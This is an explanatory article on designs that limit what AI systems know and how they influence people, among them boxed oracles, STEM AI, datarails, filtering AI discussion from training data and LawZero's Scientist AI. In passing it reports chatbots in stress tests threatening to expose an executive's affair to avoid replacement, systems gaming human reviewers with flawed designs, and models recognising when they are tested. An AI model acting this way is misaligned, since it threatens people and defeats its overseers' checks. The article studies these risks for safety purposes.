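# Limiting what AI systems know and how they influence people while keeping their ability to reason

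## The three capacities and why people want to separate them

Researchers, lawyers and legislators have proposed AI systems that reason well but have limited information, limited power to sway people, or both. Some proposals change the training data, some limit what a running system can look up, and some limit what it may say and to whom. All assume that reasoning, information and influence over people are separate enough for a designer to reduce one and keep another.

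Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to find the flaw in a bridge design. The system needs the drawings, the properties of the steel and concrete, the loads from traffic and wind, and the mechanics that relates them. It also needs the relevant parts of the design code, because what counts as a flaw depends partly on the margins the code requires. It does not need to know the engineer's name, the client's money troubles, the week's news, anything about viruses, or that it is an AI system that somebody may be testing. A few items are borderline. The site, for example, matters because of soil and earthquakes, but the engineer could supply a soil stiffness and a ground acceleration without naming the town.

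Suppose the system finds that a steel plate at one joint is too thin for the force passing through it. It could report the joint, the force and the plate's capacity, and the engineer could redo the calculation in ten minutes. Or it could report the same finding while hinting that the engineer's licence is at risk, sounding more certain than the calculation justifies, and recommending one repair when four would work. The plain report also changes what the engineer does, which is why it is useful. Because any useful answer has some influence, any workable design has to block some routes of influence while leaving others open.

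### Reasoning, information and influence

Reasoning capability is the ability to draw correct new conclusions from given information, as in proof, planning or diagnosis. In the bridge case, it lets the system identify the thin plate from the drawings and loads. Information access covers all the information a system can use, which comes from several sources.

| Source | What it is | In the bridge case |
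|---|---|---|
| Trained-in knowledge | Facts and skills that training stores in the model | Buckling formulas, typical steel strengths |
| Context | The text or other data that a user or operator supplies for the task | The drawings and load tables |
| Retrieval | Looking up outside documents and placing them in the context | The current edition of the design code |
| Live observation | Readings from cameras, sensors or screens | Strain gauges on the finished deck |
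| Memory | Notes that carry over from earlier sessions | The same engineer's last three designs |
| Inference | Conclusions the system draws from all the rest | The country, guessed from units and code references on the drawings |

What an AI system infers is hard to limit because nobody supplies it, so it can't simply be withheld. A system that reasons better also infers more from the same information.

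Social influence is a system's effect on what people believe, feel or do. Part of it comes from skill in argument, meaning how the system chooses and orders evidence. Knowledge of the person adds to it. For example, a system that knows an engineer once approved a design that later failed can bring it up to sway their decision. A relationship built over months of daily conversation makes advice harder to refuse, and so does perceived authority, which grows each time the system turns out to be right. Reach multiplies these effects. If one model advises ten thousand engineers, a slight bias toward expensive repairs affects all their bridges.

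These sources of influence overlap with the other two capacities, because skill in argument draws on reasoning and knowledge of the target is a kind of information. Relationship, authority and reach depend much more on how a company deploys the system and what people believe about it, so a designer can adjust them without changing the model's reasoning.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing minds through any communication, and manipulation is changing them by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, but usage varies. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that steer other AI agents, defines influence as working through the target's reasoning and decisions rather than by force, and distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion. In this narrower sense, persuasion means giving the target information, arguments or framings until it prefers the requested action. The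 plain bridge report would count as persuasion under either definition. The hint about the licence is closer to coercion.

### Where a language model's information sits

Most current proposals concern language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a developer has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text, and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the right continuation a little more probable. The weights come to encode information about steel, for example, because it helps predict sentences about steel, not because anyone entered it as a separate fact. The same process builds much of the model's general reasoning skill, which is why separating knowledge from reasoning is a hard problem for these systems.

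In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model on sample conversations and rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Capability gains increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, the German technology site heise's account of an international scientific review. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as ten thousand bridge inspection reports. The developer can do it, and often a customer can too.

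Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It receives a context containing the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, and produces its answer piece by piece. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that supplying information in a conversation does not by itself add lasting knowledge to the weights, though surrounding software may save the information in an external memory. In retrieval, a program searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the context. A model works closed-book when it answers from trained-in knowledge alone, and open-book when its context contains the facts it needs. Much of the hope for separating the capacities depends on open-book use. For example, a bridge checker with no trained-in knowledge of a particular design code might still apply it correctly once the engineer supplies the text.

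Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If "safe" and "unsafe" seem equally likely to the engineer, a one-word verdict carries one bit. Identifying the faulty joint among 1,024 equally likely joints carries ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and identifying one of *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits. An answer the engineer expected carries less. If the engineer is already 99 percent sure that the bridge is safe, the word "safe" carries about 0.014 of a bit. A thousand-character report, at eight bits a character, can hold up to 8,000 bits, most of which could be used for things other than the location of the flaw. Bits measure only how much information an answer carries, not how much it matters, since a one-bit verdict of "unsafe" can close a bridge.

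### The harms behind the limits

One worry is that someone will misuse a capable system's knowledge, for example by asking it how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The natural remedy is to keep the relevant facts out of the system. How much usefulness the system loses depends on its job. Leaving out virology would not affect a system that checks bridges, but it would make an assistant for vaccine researchers much less useful.

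Another worry is manipulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks with input from more than 100 experts, as part of a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy institute IISD, lists influence and manipulation under malicious use, alongside crime and cyberattacks. That category fits a propagandist who uses a model to target voters, but it fits less well when a companion chatbot keeps a lonely user talking because its training rewarded long conversations, since nobody set out to manipulate the user.

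*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026), which presents a model of how conversational agents persuade people, proposes that restricting what an agent knows about its user and the situation may help prevent manipulative influence. It also notes that an agent that helps people take up healthier habits needs that same knowledge to fit its advice to the person. Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends on the agent's purpose. The paper leaves the size of the effect to further study.

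The remaining worry is that a system will act against its operators. In the OpenAI agent cyberattacks of 2026, which hit Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, several AI agents gained access to the internet. The facts that could help an agent do this concern its own circumstances, such as how its network is set up or whether somebody is testing it. Withholding virology or user profiles would not hinder it. Anyone proposing to limit a system's information therefore has to specify what kind of information they mean.

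### Limits on inputs, outputs and autonomy

An input-side limit restricts the information that reaches a system in training or in use, such as by removing virology papers from the training data or withholding the engineer's name. An output-side limit restricts what a system may say or do, to whom, and in what form. The bridge checker, for example, might have to reply with only a joint number and a calculation. Either kind can be used against any of the harms. For instance, hiding the user's profile restricts the system's input in order to limit its output.

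Some arrangements, such as web search and memory, serve as both input and output. A web search brings documents in, but it also sends the query to an outside server, and that query can carry a message. Memory turns one session's output into the next session's input. A designer who treats search or memory only as an input will overlook what the system can send through it.

Limits on autonomy are a separate matter. For Sienicki and Sienicki, autonomy is a question of how freely a system can choose what to do and then do it while people seldom step in. A system that answers one question and stops has little of it; a system that picks its own intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and carries on has more. Requiring an engineer's approval before each step reduces autonomy and leaves information and eloquence where they were. The converse also holds, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that even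 a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. (Their word "access" means the channels through which a system affects the world, which is nearly the opposite of information access.)

### From confined oracles to current proposals

People had proposed confining powerful reasoners, and doubted it would work, before language models existed. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release. The prisoner in this story escapes by influencing the masters, and the advice may well be good.

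In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the most obvious form of confinement, an "oracle" AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Later work restricted the answers themselves, down to a choice from a short list.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the subject its standard vocabulary in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals and is close to what people now call alignment. Two forms of capability control can restrict information. Boxing limits what passes into and out of the system, in the extreme case letting it print only "yes" or "no" on a teletype. Stunting weakens the system itself, for instance by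 confining its data to a narrow field such as peptide chemistry.

Bostrom doubted both, for reasons set out in John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. A clever system could trick the human gatekeepers between the box and the world. Data that look narrow may contain clues to much else, and a strong enough mind may work out a good deal by deduction alone. Stunting is also hard to get right, because too much of it leaves an ordinary dumb program and too little leaves a system able to overcome its handicap. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* add that a controlled AI may lose out to an uncontrolled one built by somebody less careful. The same notes allow that this may be too gloomy, because a controlled system could still be nearly as useful, or could help to bring about a more stable situation. *Superintelligence 20* summarises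 Bostrom's verdict that capability control is a short-term measure and that developers will at some point want to select an AI's motivations. On this view, limits on information and influence can supplement alignment but cannot replace it.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, accepted that the measures were transitional and asked how useful they could be in the meantime. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down. Drexler's plan starts with an AI system that can already improve other AI systems. Its operators have it produce the most compact learner that can still master new subjects when suitably taught. Making the learner compact removes facts such as vocabulary, which take up space and which a teacher can easily supply later. The learner couldn't guess the missing facts either. Without outside evidence, it couldn't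 know whether to expect Chinese, English or Klingon. The operators then teach separate copies one narrow subject each and record everything they teach, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. After each task they can restart a copy from its saved state, so that it retains nothing from the questions it was asked.

Drexler's worked example is an engineering design system, which the bridge checker closely resembles. One component chats and sketches with the user, and another turns the request into a formal, essentially physical description. Specialist components use that description to generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator files the good designs in a catalogue for reuse. The components that do the engineering need no skill in conversation, which is handled by a component that does no engineering.

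Drexler acknowledged that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system might infer from samples of everyday knowledge, and that specialist systems that are safe individually could be unsafe in combination. His proposal was also only a design. He was reassured by the machine learning of the time, in which a system started with almost no knowledge and then learned from the data it was given. Developers now train language models on very broad text first, because that makes them generally capable. To narrow what a model knows, they have to remove knowledge from the trained model or filter the text before training.

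The older idea of a confined oracle persisted. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised that, if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent. Companies instead moved toward assistants that search the web, remember their users and act through software tools. Most current proposals try to remove something specific from such systems, such as one field of knowledge, one kind of lookup or one way of talking to a child. Few of their advocates expect a single limit to be enough on its own. By November 2025, developers were adopting "defence-in-depth", according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This approach combines safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release so that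 the failure of one does less damage.

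## Proposals to keep a reasoner ignorant of people or of itself

In Drexler's engineering system, the components that did the engineering did not need to communicate with people. Later proposals go further by withholding a whole subject from an AI system, such as human beings, the psychology of human error, or AI itself. Without that knowledge, the system should be less able to manipulate people or to notice when someone is testing it. Its usefulness depends on how much of its work involves the withheld subject.

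### The audit argument

A human model is a system's internal picture of how people think and react. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised caution about building one into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. This went against much of the safety research of the time. Because human values are hard to write down, researchers planned to have systems learn them from what people say, choose and approve. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems that don't learn this way.

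Their main argument is about checking. Suppose a city uses a very capable AI system to design its mass transit. Engineers first run the system in a sandbox, an isolated test setup, on data from invented cities. It returns sensible-looking plans with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

Reviewers of a transit design want a good design, but they can only observe whether it looks good to them. Review works because designs that look good usually are good. A system that knows about transit but nothing about its reviewers can make a design look good only by making it good, or by luck. A system that also models the reviewers can look for designs whose faults they will miss. If such designs are easier to produce than good ones, and training has rewarded the system for approval, it will tend to produce them.

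Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let two systems each submit 200 designs, half of them good and half bad.

| What the system knows | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Good designs among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit only | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Transit and its reviewers | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 95 of 155 (61%) |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, P(good given approved) = P(approved given good) × P(good) ÷ P(approved). For the system that models its reviewers, this gives 0.95 × 0.5 ÷ 0.775, or about 0.61. The probability falls only because more bad designs pass. The reviewers' verdict carries about 0.53 bits of information about a design's quality when the system knows only transit, and about 0.14 bits when it also models the reviewers. Anyone who only counts approvals will prefer the system that models reviewers,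 because 155 of its designs pass instead of 100.

In this calculation, the system's knowledge of its reviewers does no harm by itself. If the system used its human model only to discard drafts the reviewers would reject, 90 percent of the approved designs would still be good. The share falls when the system uses the model to get bad designs approved, by making them look better than they are or by searching for the kinds of fault that people overlook.

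Some evidence suggests that ordinary training pushes systems in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it more accurate. In the table's terms, the training raised the pass rate of bad answers.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. A student's mark reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but if the student studied past papers, it reflects skill at passing, and the higher the mark, the less it reflects knowledge of the material. The engineers want an audit that is independent of the system, as a new exam is independent of the student's revision.

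Keeping the system ignorant doesn't remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers revise the system and try again, and this selection also favours whatever gets past the reviewers. If each bad design had an independent 10 percent chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider this selection pressure weaker, because developers revise a system far less often than the system optimises its output.

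### Bugs, manipulation and the cost of not knowing people

A bug can also do more damage in a system that contains information about human preferences. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective based on what people like, the system will seek what they dislike. The same mistake in an objective about abstract puzzles would only make the system bad at puzzles.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. A code change reversed both the reward and a penalty meant to keep the language natural, so the text stayed fluent. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. It could learn to produce exactly what the raters objected to because the reward contained a good record of their objections.

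Kumar and Garrabrant add that hiding activity from people, or manipulating them, is much easier with a good psychological model, and that in the space of possible designs a system that models people lies very close to one that manipulates them. (They also mention more speculative dangers, for example that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.)

One objection to the claim about closeness is that a police analyst might fit a simple statistical model to past cases to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that the model was close to committing the perfect crime. This counts against the idea that a predictor might spontaneously turn into a manipulator. By 2021, Garrabrant was basing the case on the difficulty of oversight instead. With enough work, researchers might learn to tell from a system's internal activity whether it is thinking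 about physics or about people, but telling well-meant thoughts about people from manipulative ones seemed much harder to Garrabrant. If so, a ban on all thoughts about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on only the manipulative ones.

The main objection to the whole approach is that it limits how useful an AI system can be. A commenter on the original post made the argument in terms of bits of information. Each bit about what people want halves the set of ways the system might behave, so twenty bits narrow about a million possible behaviours to one. The most useful system will be the one that obtains the most such bits and interprets them correctly, but a system with a very good idea of what people want already understands people very well. A developer who withholds the human model may therefore lose to one who doesn't.

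The same critic doubted that a system without human models could help with anything as large as protecting the world from more dangerous AI systems. That would take a plan that changes society, and the system could not consider how society would respond. People would have to think of the plan themselves, and the system could supply only a narrow power, such as a new technology.

One reply is that this division of labour is acceptable. The system would give its owners a tool, perhaps a way to scan brains or to manufacture things atom by atom, without having to bring about any particular human reaction. The owners would handle the politics and use the time they gained to work out something better. That leaves a lot to the owners, who would especially want help predicting how other people will react to their sudden advantage. In a 2021 discussion with the critic, Garrabrant suggested brain scanning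 but could not explain how a system would get there from the problems it might learn on. Garrabrant still thought the approach had enough chance of success to deserve a lot of attention. The critic thought learning from human experts was more than a hundred times more likely to work.

Kumar and Garrabrant list usefulness among the difficulties and don't present their arguments as decisive. They also point out that tasks reveal information about the people who set them. A transit problem is about moving people, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them.

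Ignorance might still be worth having as an additional safeguard because it fails for different reasons than the others. Suppose three safeguards each have a 60 percent chance of working in an accident, and any one is enough. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If they always fail together, it is 40 percent. A mistake in how a system learned human values probably has little to do with whether it knows psychology, so those two protections may be fairly independent.

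### STEM AI

Under a 2020 proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine what the model is computing, using transparency tools, to check that its computations concern only those subjects. Such a model might design a protein, prove a theorem or find a new material. Without a detailed picture of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick its users.

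Some existing systems come close to this in narrow fields. Go programs have learned by playing against themselves, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes. Neither task requires a model of human psychology. General scientific reasoning is harder to obtain this way. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in virtual worlds to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language models get much of their general ability from human text, and a STEM AI would have to get it elsewhere.

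Grading can also teach the model about people. A program can check a finished proof without conveying much about them. But if people grade the reasoning step by step, the model learns what they find clear, plausible or suspicious, which gives it the kind of knowledge about people that the plan is supposed to avoid. If nobody grades the steps, training has to find a way of reasoning by trial and error, and the result may be alien and hard to inspect. In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant treated these as different kinds of risk and wouldn't say with confidence which was larger.

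A model restricted to permitted subjects could still design another model that considers forbidden ones. The restriction may also become less effective as systems become more capable. A system somewhat more capable than people, and ignorant of them, would have trouble deceiving them. But a far more capable system that had acquired its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it reason to study the outside world, and it could learn about people quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

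STEM AI could have great economic value despite its narrowness, because it could produce new medicines and materials. It would be of little help in making other AI systems safe, however, because that work requires thinking about what people want. A successful STEM AI could therefore leave the world with powerful new technology, including technology for building more AI, but no better understanding of how to control it. One suggested solution is to have the system work on whole-brain emulation, which means running a human brain's processes on a computer, so that emulated researchers could do the safety work. Those human minds would then run on a machine designed by a system that didn't understand them.

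### Datarails

Withholding everything about people is impractical for a product that has to talk to them. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes a much narrower restriction. He wants lawmakers to keep research on human weaknesses out of training data. These "datarails" are a counterpart to guardrails, which limit what a system may output.

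From behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make choices, the ban would cover:

- framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose although the options are the same
- anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates toward it
- loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain
- the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it
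- present bias, the pull of immediate rewards over later ones
- choice overload, herd behaviour and social normalisation.

The list would cover neuroscience research on how brain regions interact and on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany expects it to grow, and suggests research on childhood development as a relatively uncontroversial addition.

Skladany favors datarails because output limits are weak. Developers can't anticipate every trick users will try, and harm that builds up slowly over many conversations is hard to flag in any one of them. Reviewing a fixed set of training data before use looks more manageable than policing every answer afterwards. As a precedent, Skladany cites China's success in removing discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet, and argues that if states can remove material to control citizens, they can also remove it to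 protect them. The comparison may make datarails seem easier to build than they are. A censor can search for the names and dates connected with a single event, but loss aversion turns up in novels, sales manuals and family arguments without anyone naming it.

To enforce the ban, Skladany would require companies to verify that their training data left out the listed material, document how they did so, and disclose a random sample for inspection. Governments could try to get a model to reveal forbidden knowledge and pay bounties to outside hackers who succeeded. Skladany would also pursue a treaty, and expects foreign developers to comply with an American rule so that they keep access to the American market.

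A large enough random sample can reveal documents that broke the rule. If one document in 10,000 broke it, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. Questioning the model gives weaker evidence of a breach, because a model that explains anchoring well may have been trained on the research, picked up the idea from permitted text, or worked it out.

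Skladany admits that an AI might discern the same weaknesses from the way people communicate with each other, but argues that imperfect protection is no reason to leave the material in. That is reasonable if removing the material has few drawbacks and does some good. How much good it would do depends on whether models draw their persuasive power from psychology research.

The essay's opening example gives little support for datarails. In stress tests by the AI company Anthropic, chatbots read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and they often threatened to expose the affair. Datarails wouldn't affect the emails, which supplied the compromising facts, and any model could learn from ordinary fiction that people fear exposure.

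Skladany would allow limited systems for medical and public health research, and specialised educational tools, to use the banned findings in specific contexts. The educational tools would need a firewall separating them from other AI programs, the internet and other training data. These exceptions protect researchers better than ordinary users, who would have a general chatbot without the research. A user who asked why a timeshare presentation felt so hard to walk out of would get a poorer explanation, so the ban would remove some defences against manipulation as well as the means to manipulate.

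### Removing what a model could learn about AI

Other proposals let a model know about people but withhold knowledge of AI. They aim to limit situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

On this argument, a model could deceive its developers through training and testing only if it knew that it is an AI system in training, roughly how training changes it, and that less supervised use will probably follow. It would also need to know what behaviour the developers reward, and that they may shut it down or retrain it if they discover it has other goals. If they examine its internal activity, it would need to know that methods for doing this exist and how they work. A model could hardly work all this out from a little irrelevant data, but much of it is on the internet, in research papers and in forums where people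 discuss how to catch deceptive AI.

The remedy is to leave those papers and forums out of the training data. Advocates guess that removing the main alignment forums and the machine-learning preprints would eliminate about 80 percent of the relevant material with almost no loss of general capability, because these sources make up a tiny share of the text. Some authors already mark such documents with a "canary string", a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers find and exclude them, but this relies on each author remembering to add it.

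Developers want AI systems to help with AI safety research, but a system would be a poor assistant if it had never read any. The suggested solution is to train a model without the material first, screen it with whatever tests developers have, and teach it alignment research only if it passes, under close monitoring. Developers would withhold the details of their own tests even from that assistant. This is sensible, but the assistant would still end up with most of the dangerous knowledge, so its safety would depend on how good the screening had been.

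Clues in the test itself may also matter more than which documents are missing from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, and that research on its causes and whether it can be prevented is at an early stage. They reproduce reasoning from two evaluations of OpenAI's o3 model, in one of which the model noticed that the tasks made no sense and took this as a possible sign of a test. Deleting forum posts from the training data wouldn't remove that clue, although a model that had never read about AI evaluations might be less likely to infer a test from it.

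In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how removing text about AI from training data affects a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and 50 billion more of longer, higher-quality text. For the filtered version, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human beings, such as the computer HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the main training data. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of permitted ones, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text.

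Two more versions kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. One version's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then gave every version 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Some scenarios came from articles, podcasts and similar sources, and the rest came from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the first group.

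| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, with little loss of capability. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48 percent on seven capability tests and the unfiltered one 49 percent. Both scored 35 percent on school mathematics. The largest loss, five points, was on a test of spelling and other character-level skills. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run for each version, so differences this small may be due to chance.

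Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. This counts against the case for ignorance, because the model trained on unfiltered text plus good examples had seen far more about AI than the filtered one and still behaved better. Many of the added documents described an AI system that considers a harmful action, explains why it is wrong and chooses another. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about such choices. They still think it could be useful to filter out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these might help a model infer when somebody is watching.

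The experiment measured which action a model picks, which gives little evidence about whether it can recognise a test. The prompts described the models as AI assistants, so none of them lacked that information about itself. Random choice would have produced the misaligned answer half the time, close to the unfiltered model's 45 percent. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than deceiving a developer over weeks of work, which models of this size couldn't do.

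### Scientist AI: knowledge without goals

The Scientist AI takes nearly the opposite approach. It may learn as much about people as it can, and its safety is supposed to come from having no goals to use that knowledge for. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at Bengio's Montreal organisation, LawZero, proposes a model that could explain everything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of people and other AI systems.

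In their account, an agent needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (actions open to it). A system with high intelligence but few goals or affordances would have no reason to manipulate people and little opportunity to do so. The design involves several steps toward such a system.

The developers first rewrite the training data so that it records who said what, a step LawZero calls contextualisation. The statement "the Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain person wrote it at a certain time. If somebody flooded the internet with such claims, an ordinary model might come to repeat them, but the Scientist AI would mostly learn about the people making them. Contextualisation gives the system a better model of people, because the system must learn to explain why they say false things.

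The system then has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, so it can act only with the estimator's approval.

The estimator stays neutral only if training never rewards it for what its answers cause. This is difficult when a prediction affects the thing predicted. Suppose savers will panic if the estimator announces that a bank is likely to fail. Announcing a risk of 2 percent might leave the true risk at 2 percent, while announcing 99 percent would start a run and make the true risk 99 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate. But the outcome is closer to certain at 99 percent, so the expected penalty under a standard scoring rule is about 0.08 of a bit, compared with 0.14 at 2 percent. An estimator rewarded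 in training for eventual accuracy would therefore do slightly better by causing the run.

LawZero proposes asking only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the estimator announced a 2, 50 or 99 percent chance of failure. The estimator's answer to each question is not itself the announcement, so training doesn't reward the estimator for the announcement's effect on the savers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

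The audit argument applies fully to the Scientist AI, because it will know very well what looks good to people. LawZero argues that nothing in training pushes the estimator to use that knowledge to win approval. In the transit example, this approach would keep the pass rate of bad designs low by removing the reward for approval while leaving the model of people in place. This preserves far more usefulness than ignorance does, but the approach depends entirely on the training working as intended. If the estimator did acquire a hidden goal, it would have all the knowledge it needed to pursue it. Fornasiere and colleagues also require the system to set out its causal reasoning in a form that people can inspect, which they expect to make hidden goals easier to find.

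LawZero has more funding than the other ideas here. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million more in September 2026. LawZero intends to build a monitor for other companies' systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for an AI without agency that would watch other models and block their actions. LawZero is still building and testing the components.

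### Medicine, law and teaching

Each kind of ignorance would make an AI less useful for work that concerns people, such as medicine. A STEM AI with enough chemistry and biology could predict how a drug binds to its target, but it couldn't tell whether a patient who calls the pain "fine" is playing it down, or whether someone who lives alone will manage four doses a day. A doctor could supply some of this as numbers, such as the share of similar patients who finish the treatment. Datarails would leave most clinical knowledge in place but remove research on how regions of the brain interact, so a general chatbot would give a worse answer to someone asking about a parent's stroke, even if specialised research systems were exempt.

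Lawyers can express less of their work as numbers. Negligence often depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and many crimes depend on what somebody intended. A system without human models might find a contradiction between two clauses of a contract, but it couldn't predict how a judge would interpret an ambiguous one. A datarails system could do most of this work, because ordinary legal texts are full of human motives. It would be weaker in a dispute over a shop that labelled an item "was £200, now £80" but had never charged £200, because that trick works by anchoring.

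Even teaching arithmetic involves a human model. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a STEM AI could prove that the answer is 5/6. To help the pupil, a tutor has to see that they added the top numbers and then the bottom ones, and has to guess why that seemed right. Teachers could give the system a list of common mistakes, but the list would itself be a small human model. Skladany's exception for educational tools would let a tutor use research on how children think, but would require the tutor to be cut off from the internet.

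Removing text about AI would hinder these professions much less. It would matter to a lawyer suing over a chatbot's advice or a teacher preparing a lesson on how AI works, but either could paste the missing material into the context. The model would then have that information, at least for that conversation.

The Scientist AI would keep its knowledge of people, but LawZero may not let the public use all of it. To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Read literally, the rule would also stop a doctor from asking whether a patient will finish a course of treatment, or a teacher from asking what a pupil is likely to get wrong. It even seems to bar one of their own examples of a useful question, whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, because the answer depends on what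 drivers and companies do.

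## Whether knowledge can be separated from reasoning inside a model

A developer who hasn't filtered unwanted knowledge out of the training data has to remove it from the trained model. Removal is safe only if the model's other abilities don't depend on the same weights, and they may well depend on them, because pretraining builds knowledge and reasoning skill together. For example, if a model that checks bridge designs relies on some of the same weights for calculating forces and for its knowledge of virology, deleting that knowledge could make it worse at checking bridges. If knowledge and reasoning are separate enough, the developer can delete the knowledge and supply any missing facts in the context.

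### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, found a partial separation between knowledge and reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they split a model's weights into components and ranked them by how much the model's predictions depend on each one.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the model's weights. Training moves the model downhill into a valley, where the ground rises steeply in some directions and stays almost flat in others. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot in a high-curvature direction but only a little in a flat one.

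Ranking the directions in a model's weights by their average curvature over many texts puts the mechanisms those texts share at the top and memorised passages at the bottom. A passage that the model has memorised word for word usually has high curvature in some direction, because a small change to the weights is enough to lose it. But each passage depends on a different direction, so the average curvature of each of these directions is low. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others, its average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of only 1 for all thousand texts has an average ten times as high.

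Calculating the curvature exactly would take a number for every pair of weights. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 11,000 columns has 44 million weights, and so almost two quadrillion pairs. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the curvature. A describes how the signals entering the weight matrix vary together. G does the same for the gradients at the weight matrix's output, which measure how much a change in each output would change the loss. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. In the example, G and A together have only about 137 million entries.

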